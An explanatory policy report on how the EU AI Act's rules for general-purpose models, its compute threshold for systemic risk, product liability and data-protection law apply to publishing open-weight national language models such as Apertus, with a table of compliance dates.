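The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, regulates general-purpose models, which include nearly all the language models that national developers build. It exempts open models from some paperwork. A developer need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that bars commercial use does not qualify.

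The developer's two remaining duties are to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including publishers' opt-outs, and to publish a summary of its training content. Apertus exceeds both requirements, since anyone can rebuild most of its training data.

The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of what it can do. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

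Apertus is closer to the threshold than its modest reputation suggests. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and has trained on about 17 trillion tokens, counting the additional training for version 1.5:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

That is about 70 per cent of the limit. If the team trained a model of the same size on 24 trillion tokens for Apertus 2.0, it would exceed the limit, although the model might still be much less capable than GLM-5.3 at anything dangerous. Computing power is easy to count, but it is a better measure of the developer's effort than of the risk.

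A developer that adapts someone else's model seldom takes on these duties. The Commission's guidelines treat it as the provider of a new model only if the adaptation used more than about a third of the computing used for the original. Adding 100 billion tokens to a model trained on 18 trillion comes to about half a per cent of the original training. The rule spares small developers, but it would also spare a developer that had fine-tuned a strong base model into a good hacking tool.

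The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed several deadlines, but it did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, gives the date when enforcement began. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the later dates for AI systems, and Tech Jacks Solutions gives the date for older models.

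| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for newly published general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office can investigate and impose penalties |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems already on the market must mark the text, images and sound they generate |
| 2 August 2027 | Models published before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit checks |
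| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices |

European public developers get no extra time to comply when they release a recent model. Portugal's Amália came out in July 2026, so its developers needed a copyright policy and a training summary from the start. The rules on marking output and on high-risk uses fall mainly on whoever turns the weights into a service, such as a hospital or the operator of a chat website.

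The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk, but publication changes how a developer can comply. The developer has to do nearly all its risk reduction before release because it cannot update every copy, and it will learn of serious incidents only if users or journalists report them. The Act lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open model could take down its download page and ask Hugging Face to remove the model, but people could keep running private copies.

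### The developer's own exposure

Apache 2.0 supplies a model "as is" and rules out the developer's liability as far as the law allows. This protects the developer against people who accepted the licence, but a bank that never accepted it could still sue for negligence if a thief used the model to steal from it. The bank would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the loss, which would be difficult if the thief could have used a better Chinese model. Low marginal risk therefore helps the developer defend against such a claim, as well as supporting the decision to publish.

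The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness. It covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but not free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A university that only publishes weights should normally be exempt, while a company that builds them into a product is liable for its defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a state-backed company that publishes a model to attract paying customers.

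The harm to a country's reputation may be greater than the legal cost. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last and treated the result as a problem for Europe as well as for the company, because the European Union leads in AI safety regulation. Newspapers call Apertus "the Swiss model", and they would probably still call it Swiss if criminals used a version with the safeguards removed. The choice of licence helps a little. Meta requires adapted versions to carry the name Llama, whereas Apache 2.0 gives users no right to the developer's trademarks, so a developer can object when a copy without the safeguards uses its name.

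Unlawful training data is a risk even for a weak model. If a court found that a ministry had trained its model on pirated novels, and the ministry sold access only through an API, it could switch the model off, remove the novels and retrain it. If the ministry had published the weights, it could take the same steps with its own copy but might still owe damages for the copies in circulation. Personal data raises the same problem. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that regulators could order a developer to erase a model trained unlawfully on such data, but the developer can erase only the copies it holds.

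Companies that had built on the model would also have to decide whether to keep using it. A careful bank would probably stop, and a national developer would find it harder to win the bank back than to retrain the model.

Checking the data before release costs far less, which is one reason the Swiss team's strict rules may be worth some lost performance. Apertus 1.5 also requires users to log in on Hugging Face and share an email address, so the developers can email them to explain what is wrong with a version and ask them to delete it. This is only a partial remedy, because the developers cannot check whether anyone deletes the model or reach people who got their copy from somebody else.
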